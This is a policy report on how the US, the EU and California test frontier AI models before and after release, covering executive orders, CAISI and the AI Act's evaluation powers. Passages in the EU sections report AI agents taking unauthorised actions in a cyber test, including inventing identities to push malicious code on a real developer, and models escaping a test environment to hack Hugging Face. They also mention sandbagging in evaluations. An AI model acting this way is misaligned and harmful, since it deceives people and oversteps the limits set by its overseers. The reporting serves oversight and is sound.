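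Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of very large models to give the federal government their training plans, security measures and red-teaming results. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, and set the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute, ten times the EU's figure. A summary by the law firm Linklaters, *New U.S. AI Executive Order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*, describes these as testing and reporting requirements, but the order set no consequence for a bad test result.

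President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. The US AI Safety Institute remained open after the revocation. The Biden administration had set it up in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department. In 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements didn't provide for any public account of the tests and left out other frontier developers.

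In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that he complained of "censorship and regulations" and promised that standards would no longer limit innovators, although the institute had worked through voluntary agreements. Lutnick told CAISI to help companies write voluntary standards, make agreements with developers, and run unclassified tests for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. He also wanted it to examine foreign models for backdoors, hidden ways for an outsider to control a system.

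The centre's work seems to have changed little despite its new name. It continued testing models and published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek, although many people had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

### More than 40 evaluations

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing its total to five of the leading American developers, not including Meta. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI action plan.

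CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased state-of-the-art models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers "frequently" gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

Testing models with reduced safeguards lets CAISI, like the British institute, measure a model's abilities and not just its refusals. In classified settings, testers can also ask about the steps an amateur would get wrong in building a real weapon, without publishing those steps.

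The figure of 40 is harder to interpret because it appears to include assessments after release as well as before, and NIST did not list the models or say how long the tests took. NIST also wrote that the agreements lead to "voluntary product improvements" but gave no example. This is plausible, since Anthropic had credited government researchers with improving its defences in 2025, but the number of tests doesn't indicate how often such improvements happen.

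### How Executive Order 14409 works

By the time of those agreements, the White House was planning something larger, which some officials compared to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Anthropic had announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony in late May, then cancelled it after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against the draft overnight. Trump explained that he didn't want a "blocker" in the race with China. On 2 June he signed a very similar order, which cut the maximum government preview from 90 days to 30.

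Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out the testing scheme. As a first step, it gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the signals intelligence service) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. NIST, CAISI's parent, had only a consulting role. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would presumably fall outside the scheme.

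A model that reaches a certain score becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. Trump's order does not define the term or give a figure for computing power. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, warns that developers may therefore not know in advance whether their models qualify.

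Under the voluntary framework that the agencies had to design, a developer can ask the government during a model's development whether the model qualifies.

If it does, the developer can give the government access for "up to 30 days" before the model goes to other trusted partners. This period is counted back from the date the partners get the model, not from the public launch. If a developer plans to give a model to a few banks on 1 October and to everyone on 15 October, the government could have it from 1 September at the earliest. A developer that handed it over on 28 September, leaving testers three days, would also comply with the order. The order requires protection for the developer's secrets but does not specify whether testers get a version without safeguards.

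The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. Early access is meant to let operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, use a powerful model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before criminals can use it to exploit them. This aim is sensible, but early access is also commercially valuable, and Trump set no criteria for choosing who gets it.

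The final clause of section 3 bars reading the section as authority for mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting", so an agency can't cite it as a reason to block a release. But a later section expressly preserves the powers agencies have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models.

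Section 3 does not specify a response to any test result. Even if the NSA found that a model could disable a power grid, the order would not require the developer to change the model or delay its release.

### A finished framework that nobody has published

A White House official told Semafor that the agencies had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before the White House briefed companies on 4 August. Companies that were not invited had to consider joining a scheme without knowing its terms.

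Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish its AI framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Axios reported that the framework was expected to cover confidentiality, protection against untrustworthy insiders, intellectual property and other terms of government access. Officials also discussed open-source models at the briefing, which Nvidia staff attended. It was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner.

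The NSA has a leading role in the scheme. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that later in August the agency's deputy director would not name the companies taking part. The word "all" in the headline is hard to reconcile with a scheme that covers only models above a threshold, though the agency may need to look at many models to find the ones that qualify.

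On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the liberal Center for American Progress to the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to release the framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the signatories accepted that parts might have to stay secret for national security reasons, but argued that the government had a duty to disclose its standards and procedures. They worried that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would disadvantage small and open-source developers, and that Congress was trying to write laws on frontier AI without having seen the main federal policy on it.

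The White House had still not published the framework the next day, according to CBS News (2026), and there is no sign that it has done so since. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long reviews actually last, how much access officials get, or what they do when they find a problem.

### Is it voluntary?

Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" that would let officials extend their control over AI. Both objections can be right, because a developer with no legal duty to cooperate may still be afraid to refuse.

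The best evidence for Thierer's view comes from the weeks before the framework existed. On 26 June, two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic's models, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited launch and knew who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", since the company had planned to make the model available to everyone. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

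The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) treats the two episodes as parts of one system, in which the punishment of Anthropic made the request to OpenAI hard to refuse. OpenAI's own account establishes that there was a request and that it delayed a release. The link with Anthropic is a reasonable inference, because any company would have noticed what had just happened to its main rival. The think tank concedes that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate, but is concerned that a president could use the same informal power to favour a friendly company or demand changes to a model's answers about politics.

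The arrangement was not quite licensing, however, because it gave the government some of the control of a licensing system without the rules that normally limit it. A company that applies for a licence usually knows the conditions and can challenge a refusal, but OpenAI did not know the conditions and could not challenge a refusal.

### A testing centre without a permanent director

Meanwhile, CAISI, the obvious body to do this work in public, was losing leaders. In April 2026 the government hired Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, as director, and reportedly pushed him out after four days. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned within months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

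The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and by August members of Congress were asking why. The centre has given no public reason, which could be a shortage of staff, a move to classified work, or political pressure. Whatever the reason, customers and researchers who want to know how a new American model performed in government tests have to rely on what its developer chooses to disclose.

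In the autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name presumably follows from a 29 September order in which Trump told officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

The centre still has only $10 million a year. If each specialist cost $250,000 in pay and overheads, that would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year for three years and give the centre the basis in law it lacks, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

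In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both are possible, but the new arrangement probably doesn't explain why the reports stopped, because they had stopped months earlier.

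The centre's purpose is also unclear. Six large companies promised in September's White House Accord to arrange their own outside audits. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group that works on technology, asked what role government testing would then have.

### The American AI Security Act

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testers are useful but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. On 10 November 2026, he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make that review compulsory.

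According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information on training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber-attacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which it could extend once by another 30. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway.

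The bill went to two House committees, on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence. The table compares it with the earlier federal arrangements.

| | 2023 order | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | Yes, until January 2025 | No | No | Yes, if Congress passes it |
| Who tests | The developer | CAISI, with other agencies | Federal agencies | The NSA |
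| Dangers | Those covered by red-teaming | National security risks | Hacking | Hacking; chemical, biological and radiological weapons |
| Time | Continuing reports | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | 30 days, plus 30 if extended |
| What follows | Nothing set | Voluntary improvements | Nothing set | The developer generally follows the NSA's recommendations or doesn't deploy |

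The main argument for mandatory testing is that some companies might not volunteer. The Congressional Research Service lists three ways in which the voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model: a major developer may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short. A law requiring participation would directly fix the first. The developers most likely to refuse are presumably those with the weakest safeguards or the most to lose from a delay, so a voluntary scheme may miss the models that most need testing. Gottheimer denies that he wants to stifle innovation, and argues in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* that reviews would let America "win the race the right way".

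The White House argues for a voluntary scheme in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on the grounds that private companies lead the world in AI and the government should work with them rather than burden them. Speed also matters to defenders, because while a hospital waits to use a new model to find its own security flaws, somebody else might find them. The strongest support for this position is that CAISI got unreleased models from leading developers, often with the safeguards removed, without any power to compel them. Compulsion might also make a company's engineers less forthcoming, as it might in Britain.

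Although the scheme is voluntary, it has still restricted when companies can release their models, as OpenAI found in June. Congress could limit the government's power in the same law that binds developers, which is a good argument for legislation even for people who distrust the agencies that would carry it out. The Center for American Progress, for example, wants any power to restrict a model to come with mandatory disclosure and judicial review.

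Capacity is the weak point of Gottheimer's bill. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes of a different proposal, for compulsory review by CAISI, that a deadline of this kind makes the requirement only as strong as the agency's staffing. The NSA is far larger than CAISI, but full expert testing of one model takes several weeks, and Anthropic and OpenAI released three models between them on 22 September alone. If the law also covers every substantial modification, reviewers could have a long queue. A model might then reach the public because its review was late, without the developer breaching any legal duty.

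Without the deadline, however, an understaffed or hostile agency could block a model indefinitely by doing nothing. One compromise would be to apply the deadline only to models that do well on a short first test, though this would rely heavily on that test.

### The NSA as both author and judge of the standard

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it, so no outside experts can catch a mistake. If the benchmark overstated how well models hack, for example, the people who designed it would also be applying it, and neither developers nor the public could see the problem.

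The order's wording is slightly less clear than this. The reference to the director making "such a determination" comes right after a clause about setting the threshold, while developers are to "engage the Federal Government" to learn whether a particular model qualifies. The unpublished framework may divide the work further. But Ropes & Gray also read the order as leaving the final decision to the NSA, and no other agency has a clear power to overrule it.

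It isn't unusual for one agency to write a standard and check compliance with it. The Associated Press points out that the federal road safety agency both sets vehicle standards and crash-tests cars. That agency shares its crash data, so a carmaker or a university can find errors, and the public can normally comment on a proposed federal standard before it takes effect. The NSA's benchmark is open to neither kind of correction, so its secrecy is a stronger reason to object than the agency's double role.

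Some secrecy is justified, because published test questions could end up in models' training data and the tests might reveal which weaknesses in American networks worry the government most. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing the threshold that triggers a review, just as export rules for computer chips use public measures such as processor speed. The threshold might be a stated amount of computing power, or the ability to complete a certain kind of attack without human help. Developers would then know roughly whether their models would face review, and outsiders could ask why a model above the threshold had not been reviewed.

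The Federation of American Scientists proposes a second review of the evaluation standards by federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or those run by the non-profit MITRE. Cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't take money from the developers whose models they would examine. However, they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would probably be good at finding technical errors but less willing to contradict the NSA on a decision it cared about.

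A wrong decision would matter more under Gottheimer's bill than under the order. If a model is designated by mistake under the order, a willing developer gives the government a preview of at most 30 days. If the government fails to designate a model that it should have, it misses an early look. Under the bill, the NSA's judgment could keep a product off the market. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks for intelligence, so it could use a model that finds unknown flaws and might prefer to have that model to itself for as long as the law allows. If Congress gives the agency power over releases, it will need to let someone else with the same clearances see the evidence and hear a developer's appeal.

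## The European Union's legal duty to evaluate

The European Union's AI Act already makes testing compulsory, as Gottheimer's bill would, but it works differently. The developer evaluates its own model and can release it without anyone's approval. The European Commission can then ask for the evidence, run its own tests and, if necessary, make the developer withdraw the model. The duty to evaluate has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

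### How a model enters the category

The duty covers general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51 of the Act, a model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model that it considers equivalent, based on factors such as its size, benchmark results and number of users.

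As a shortcut, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers usually estimate this number with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and correcting the error during training takes about four more, which gives the 6.

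Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) operations, or 3.6 × 10^25. This is 3.6 times the European threshold of 10^25 and 36% of the 10^26 threshold in California's law. The same model would cross the European threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens and California's after about 42 trillion.

A developer chooses both numbers before training begins, so it can predict whether the model will cross the threshold. The Act requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission can reject the argument.

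This threshold can miss capable models, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. For example, a model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion per token would take about 2.9 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens. That is less than a third of the European threshold, yet the model might outperform older ones that are well above it. The Commission would have to notice such a model and designate it individually.

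Developers also have more time to comply for models they put on the market before August 2025, generally until 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing (red-teaming). The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

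Article 55 is stronger than the voluntary texts that asked only for tests, because it also requires developers to reduce risk. A developer that found its model could help a beginner make a pathogen, and did nothing, would probably break the law. But the article doesn't define an unacceptable result, or require developers to use outside testers, publish their findings or test on particular dates.

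### How the code of practice fills the gaps

The code's safety and security chapter gives much of this detail for companies that sign it. The table compares the two texts on each of the seven parts of a commitment.

| Part | AI Act | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Developers of systemic-risk models | Companies that sign |
| Models | Those with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | The same |
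| When | No testing schedule | Full assessment before release, lighter tests at planned points |
| Access | No right for outside testers | Outside evaluators for most new models |
| Standard | State of the art, including adversarial testing | Rigorous, reproducible tests with state-of-the-art elicitation |
| What follows | The developer must reduce systemic risks | No release while the company judges a risk unacceptable |
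| Who learns | Authorities, through incident reports and requests | The AI Office, through a model report |

Signatories must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other dangers. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale harms that developers must address.

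The code sets fairly demanding standards for test quality. Evaluators need relevant expertise, enough time and computing power, and versions of the model that let them measure its abilities properly. They should try to prevent a model from deliberately underperforming, and their methods should be good enough for others to reproduce the results.

Companies must also use qualified, independent outside evaluators unless the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been fully assessed, or they searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, they must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

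Both exceptions are reasonable in principle. Repeating weeks of expert testing on a smaller version of a model would waste scarce time, and a company can't hire outside evaluators if none are available. But the company itself compares the new model with the earlier one, and two models with similar benchmark scores may still differ in some dangerous skill. How often the second exception applies depends on how many outside evaluators the market can supply.

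In the model report, the company describes the model, its evaluations and safeguards, and why it believes the remaining risk is acceptable. The company also includes any reports by outside evaluators or explains why there were none. The AI Office gets the report by the time the model goes on the market, or a little later if the company sends an interim version. The public may get only a summary, and only if publishing one would help to assess or reduce systemic risk.

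The company still sets its own levels of acceptable risk, as in the frontier safety frameworks, but under EU law a regulator can read and question its reasoning.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, but Article 55 still applies to any model above the threshold that it offers in Europe, so it must demonstrate compliance another way. The Commission has indicated that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information.

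### From a question to a fine

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues", which are private discussions with developers, as the AI Office's first choice for checking compliance. The office held these dialogues for a year before it gained formal powers, and it plans to use those powers when dialogues aren't enough.

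The first formal step is a request for information under Article 91, in which the AI Office can ask for technical documents, model reports and other evidence. The office must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn the company about fines for misleading answers, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

The Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient, or if its Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, issues a "qualified alert" about systemic risk. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

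Under Article 93, the Commission can then require a company to meet its obligations or, where an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, to add protections. The company may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can accept and make legally binding. The Commission can then close the matter without finding that the company broke the law, much as it does in competition cases.

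The most drastic measure is to require the company to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A government evaluation can lead to an enforceable demand for safeguards or withdrawal, a link between tests and consequences that most earlier commitments lacked. But no score triggers such a demand automatically. The Commission has to decide that its concern is serious enough, and defend that decision in court if the company challenges it.

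Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Commission can also impose a fine earlier in the process for refusing to supply information or access. Christoph gives a cap of 1% for such refusals, but Mondaq and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian news report, give 3%, which matches Article 101 of the Act. Mondaq attributes the 1% figure to a separate rule for providers of AI systems.

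The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company has infringed the Act. Because the duty to reduce systemic risk is broad, a plainly dangerous model would probably satisfy the second condition, but officials would have to make that case quickly and with incomplete evidence.

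### What a Commission evaluation can compel

The same regulation, which took effect on 10 August 2026, contains the rules for the Commission's own evaluations. The Commission first issues a formal decision specifying what access it needs and by when. It can also set minimum requirements for the model's speed, so a company can't meet the deadline by providing access that is too slow for serious testing.

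Besides access through a chat window or an API (a connection that lets other software use the model), the Commission may ask for access to the source code, the model's weights (its trained parameters), or the infrastructure that hosts the model. Evaluators may also need to inspect and change the system's internal state while using it. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but the regulation permits as much access as the company's own employees have.

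Officials could therefore compare a model with and without its safeguards, or train a copy of it further. Britain's AISI tries to negotiate similar access, whereas the Commission can fine a company that refuses to provide it.

It can also require the company to switch off any logging that would record the tests, as far as necessary to protect their integrity and confidentiality, while AISI can only ask for this.

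Switching off a developer's logs would make the developer less able to spot accidents like the one during AISI's cyber tests. Wright (2026) reports in *AI Round-Up* that in late July 2026, agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented identities and tried to persuade a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI's security staff noticed the activity in their own internet traffic and contained it in about an hour. A Commission evaluator who had switched off the developer's logs would need equally good monitoring.

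The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests, choosing them through an open call, a standing list, the Scientific Panel or a procurement procedure. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. A contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably unavoidable because many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with the companies that build them.

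The developer can object to an expert's appointment. If the Commission issues preliminary findings, the developer gets at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. This period restarts whenever the Commission takes an investigative step, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

The regulation doesn't specify which tests the Commission should run or how long they should last, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the results. A company could therefore correct a serious fault after an evaluation without the public learning that the Commission had found it.

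### The first information requests

The Commission began using its formal powers within weeks, by sending requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and Wright both date the requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* and Borak (2026), a reporter at the regulatory news service MLex, had both covered the requests by 26 August. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) places on the weekend of 29 August. Mätzler, whose law firm represents model developers, says the letters were titled "Simple request for information".

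The Commission sent requests about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies. It also sent requests about safety to some developers of the most advanced models, but didn't name them. Virkkunen told Euractiv that officials hadn't written to every developer because they had already been in close contact with some. So a company that received no letter may have satisfied the Commission, or may have been talking to it in private.

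The safety questions covered how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. The questions about access and recommendations are particularly useful because the answers should show how much a company's outside testing involved.

A company that ignores a request isn't fined immediately, but Euractiv explains that the Commission can issue a further request, after which the company risks a fine. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. There is no public sign so far of an evaluation under Article 92, a corrective measure or a fine.

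Four months is a short time for any of those. Christoph compares the AI Office's position with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for large online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X within months of the law starting to apply and then opened several others, but none of them produced a fine in the first year. He argues that the cases still made companies take the law more seriously.

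### Access for the cybersecurity agency

While the AI Office was sending out questions, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was trying to get access to the models. ENISA helps governments and institutions defend themselves against attacks, so it had good reason to want a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos.

In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission had not yet reached an agreement with Anthropic about Mythos after four or five meetings, and its spokesman would not confirm whether it had formally asked for access.

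Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that Anthropic proposed access for ENISA in late May, and that the two sides then spent months negotiating its type and scope. The American restrictions on foreign users complicated the talks. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, but the agency would not get the newer Mythos 5.1, which AISI had also failed to get before release.

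ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by then, according to Bénin Web TV's *IA : l’ENISA teste GPT-6 Astra et Claude Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI had launched Astra on 3 September and classified it as its first model with "critical" cyber capabilities. ENISA's access was announced a week after launch, so the announcement isn't evidence of testing before release.

Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen had told the European Parliament that access to models would become mandatory "where necessary" from August. Yet ENISA got access to Mythos in September by negotiation. This doesn't show that the legal power is useless, because the talks began before it existed, and Article 92 lets the Commission check compliance and investigate systemic risks, not help a cybersecurity agency prepare for attacks. The threat of being forced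 to give access may also have encouraged Anthropic to agree.

Mythos 5.1 is a harder case because the AI Act applies to models that companies put on the European market. The Commission, like a British regulator, would therefore have had a weak basis for demanding access to it. Even if a model were on sale in Europe, the American government could forbid an American developer to share what the Commission had ordered it to share. European law can penalize the company for refusing, but can't exempt it from the American order.

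### Testing before release

The Commission's authority is also uncertain while a model is still in development. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the New York Times found that the incident's status under the Act was unclear because the Act generally exempts testing before release. Euractiv reported that OpenAI did notify the EU of the incident under the Act.

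The exemption suits ordinary products much better than autonomous agents. An ordinary product can't hurt customers until they buy it, but an agent may reach outside systems during tests of whether it is dangerous. The code partly fills this gap by having signatories assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But if a company breaks one of those commitments before the model reaches the market, it could argue that the Commission has no power to act yet.

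### Cost and secrecy

Some companies think the rules already go too far. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Google signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the rules could slow AI in Europe and expose trade secrets.

The direct cost of testing is probably modest for the companies concerned. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10^25 operations would take about seven million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. Employing ten specialists at $250,000 a year each to evaluate the model for three months would cost about $625,000, or 4% to 5% of the training cost. The share would be smaller for larger training runs, though computing power for the tests would add to the cost.

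Delay could cost much more, since a competitor might release a similar model during testing. The exception for similarly safe models reduces this risk, and the Act doesn't make companies wait for the Commission's approval. The cost objection will become stronger if chips get cheaper and the threshold stays at 10^25, because smaller companies will then cross it. The Commission can adjust the threshold.

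The secrecy objection is more serious, because a model's weights are among a developer's most valuable assets and anyone who stole them could remove the safeguards. When reporters asked in May how the Commission would protect any models it received, its spokesman promised to take the necessary precautions but gave no details.

The July regulation requires the Commission to assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing them, and requires experts to keep what they learn confidential. In a case that could lead to a fine, the Commission must protect business secrets when it shares documents with another party. These rules resemble those for other sensitive investigations, and they don't remove the danger of a spy or a careless contractor. A good evaluation won't always need a copy of the weights, however. Testing on the developer's premises, with the Commission's staff controlling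 the questions, would often reduce the risk to both sides.

### A unit of about 40 people

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office has 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Other counts of the safety team range from 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) to the "over 40" that Virkkunen gave Parliament. She added that most of the team have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

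That is a small team, given that even the NSA could struggle to review every new model. The office's work also extends well beyond frontier models. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts its responsibilities at well over 100, and a recent amendment to the Act gave it more AI systems to supervise. The safety unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal.

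The office is adding staff, but slowly. The Commission has proposed 38 extra posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. A report by the organisation Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Swedish report *EU blir världens AI-polis*, from Dagens PS, attributes the slow recruitment largely to rigid EU pay scales that can't compete with AI companies' salaries.

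The Commission doesn't have to do most of the testing, which is the best answer to these doubts. Developers have to test their own models, and signatories must usually bring in outsiders, so officials can concentrate on reports that look weak. Officials can also call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which has begun meeting. The office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. It also has channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models, which may reveal problems missing from the model reports.

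Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI wants the office to focus its limited staff on the few developers with the most capable models. That would make sense, because a few thorough evaluations would probably reveal more than brief checks of every developer. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology Europe worries that recent hacking incidents will draw all the attention to cybersecurity and loss of control. A small team could reasonably evaluate only a few companies and still examine several kinds of danger at each.

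The Commission may lack political will as well as staff. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a competition law, and most of the developers the AI Office supervises are American. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, has already complained that enforcement of the AI Act is not at the level he wants. Private dialogue lets the Commission get results without a public fight, but it also makes it hard to tell whether the Commission is being patient or is reluctant to enforce the Act. A completed evaluation of one leading model, with a public summary of what the Commission asked for and what the developer changed, would be much better evidence than another round of questionnaires.

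## Legal duties outside the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers to test their models, while California and New York mostly require them to publish a testing policy and follow it. China requires a test that has little to do with frontier risks, and most other governments have only given advice.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 was the first American state law specifically about frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A California Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that focuses on transparency. The law's effective date is 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

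*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), archived by AGORA, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Most of its evaluation duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up that trained a covered model but had less revenue would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but not its test results.

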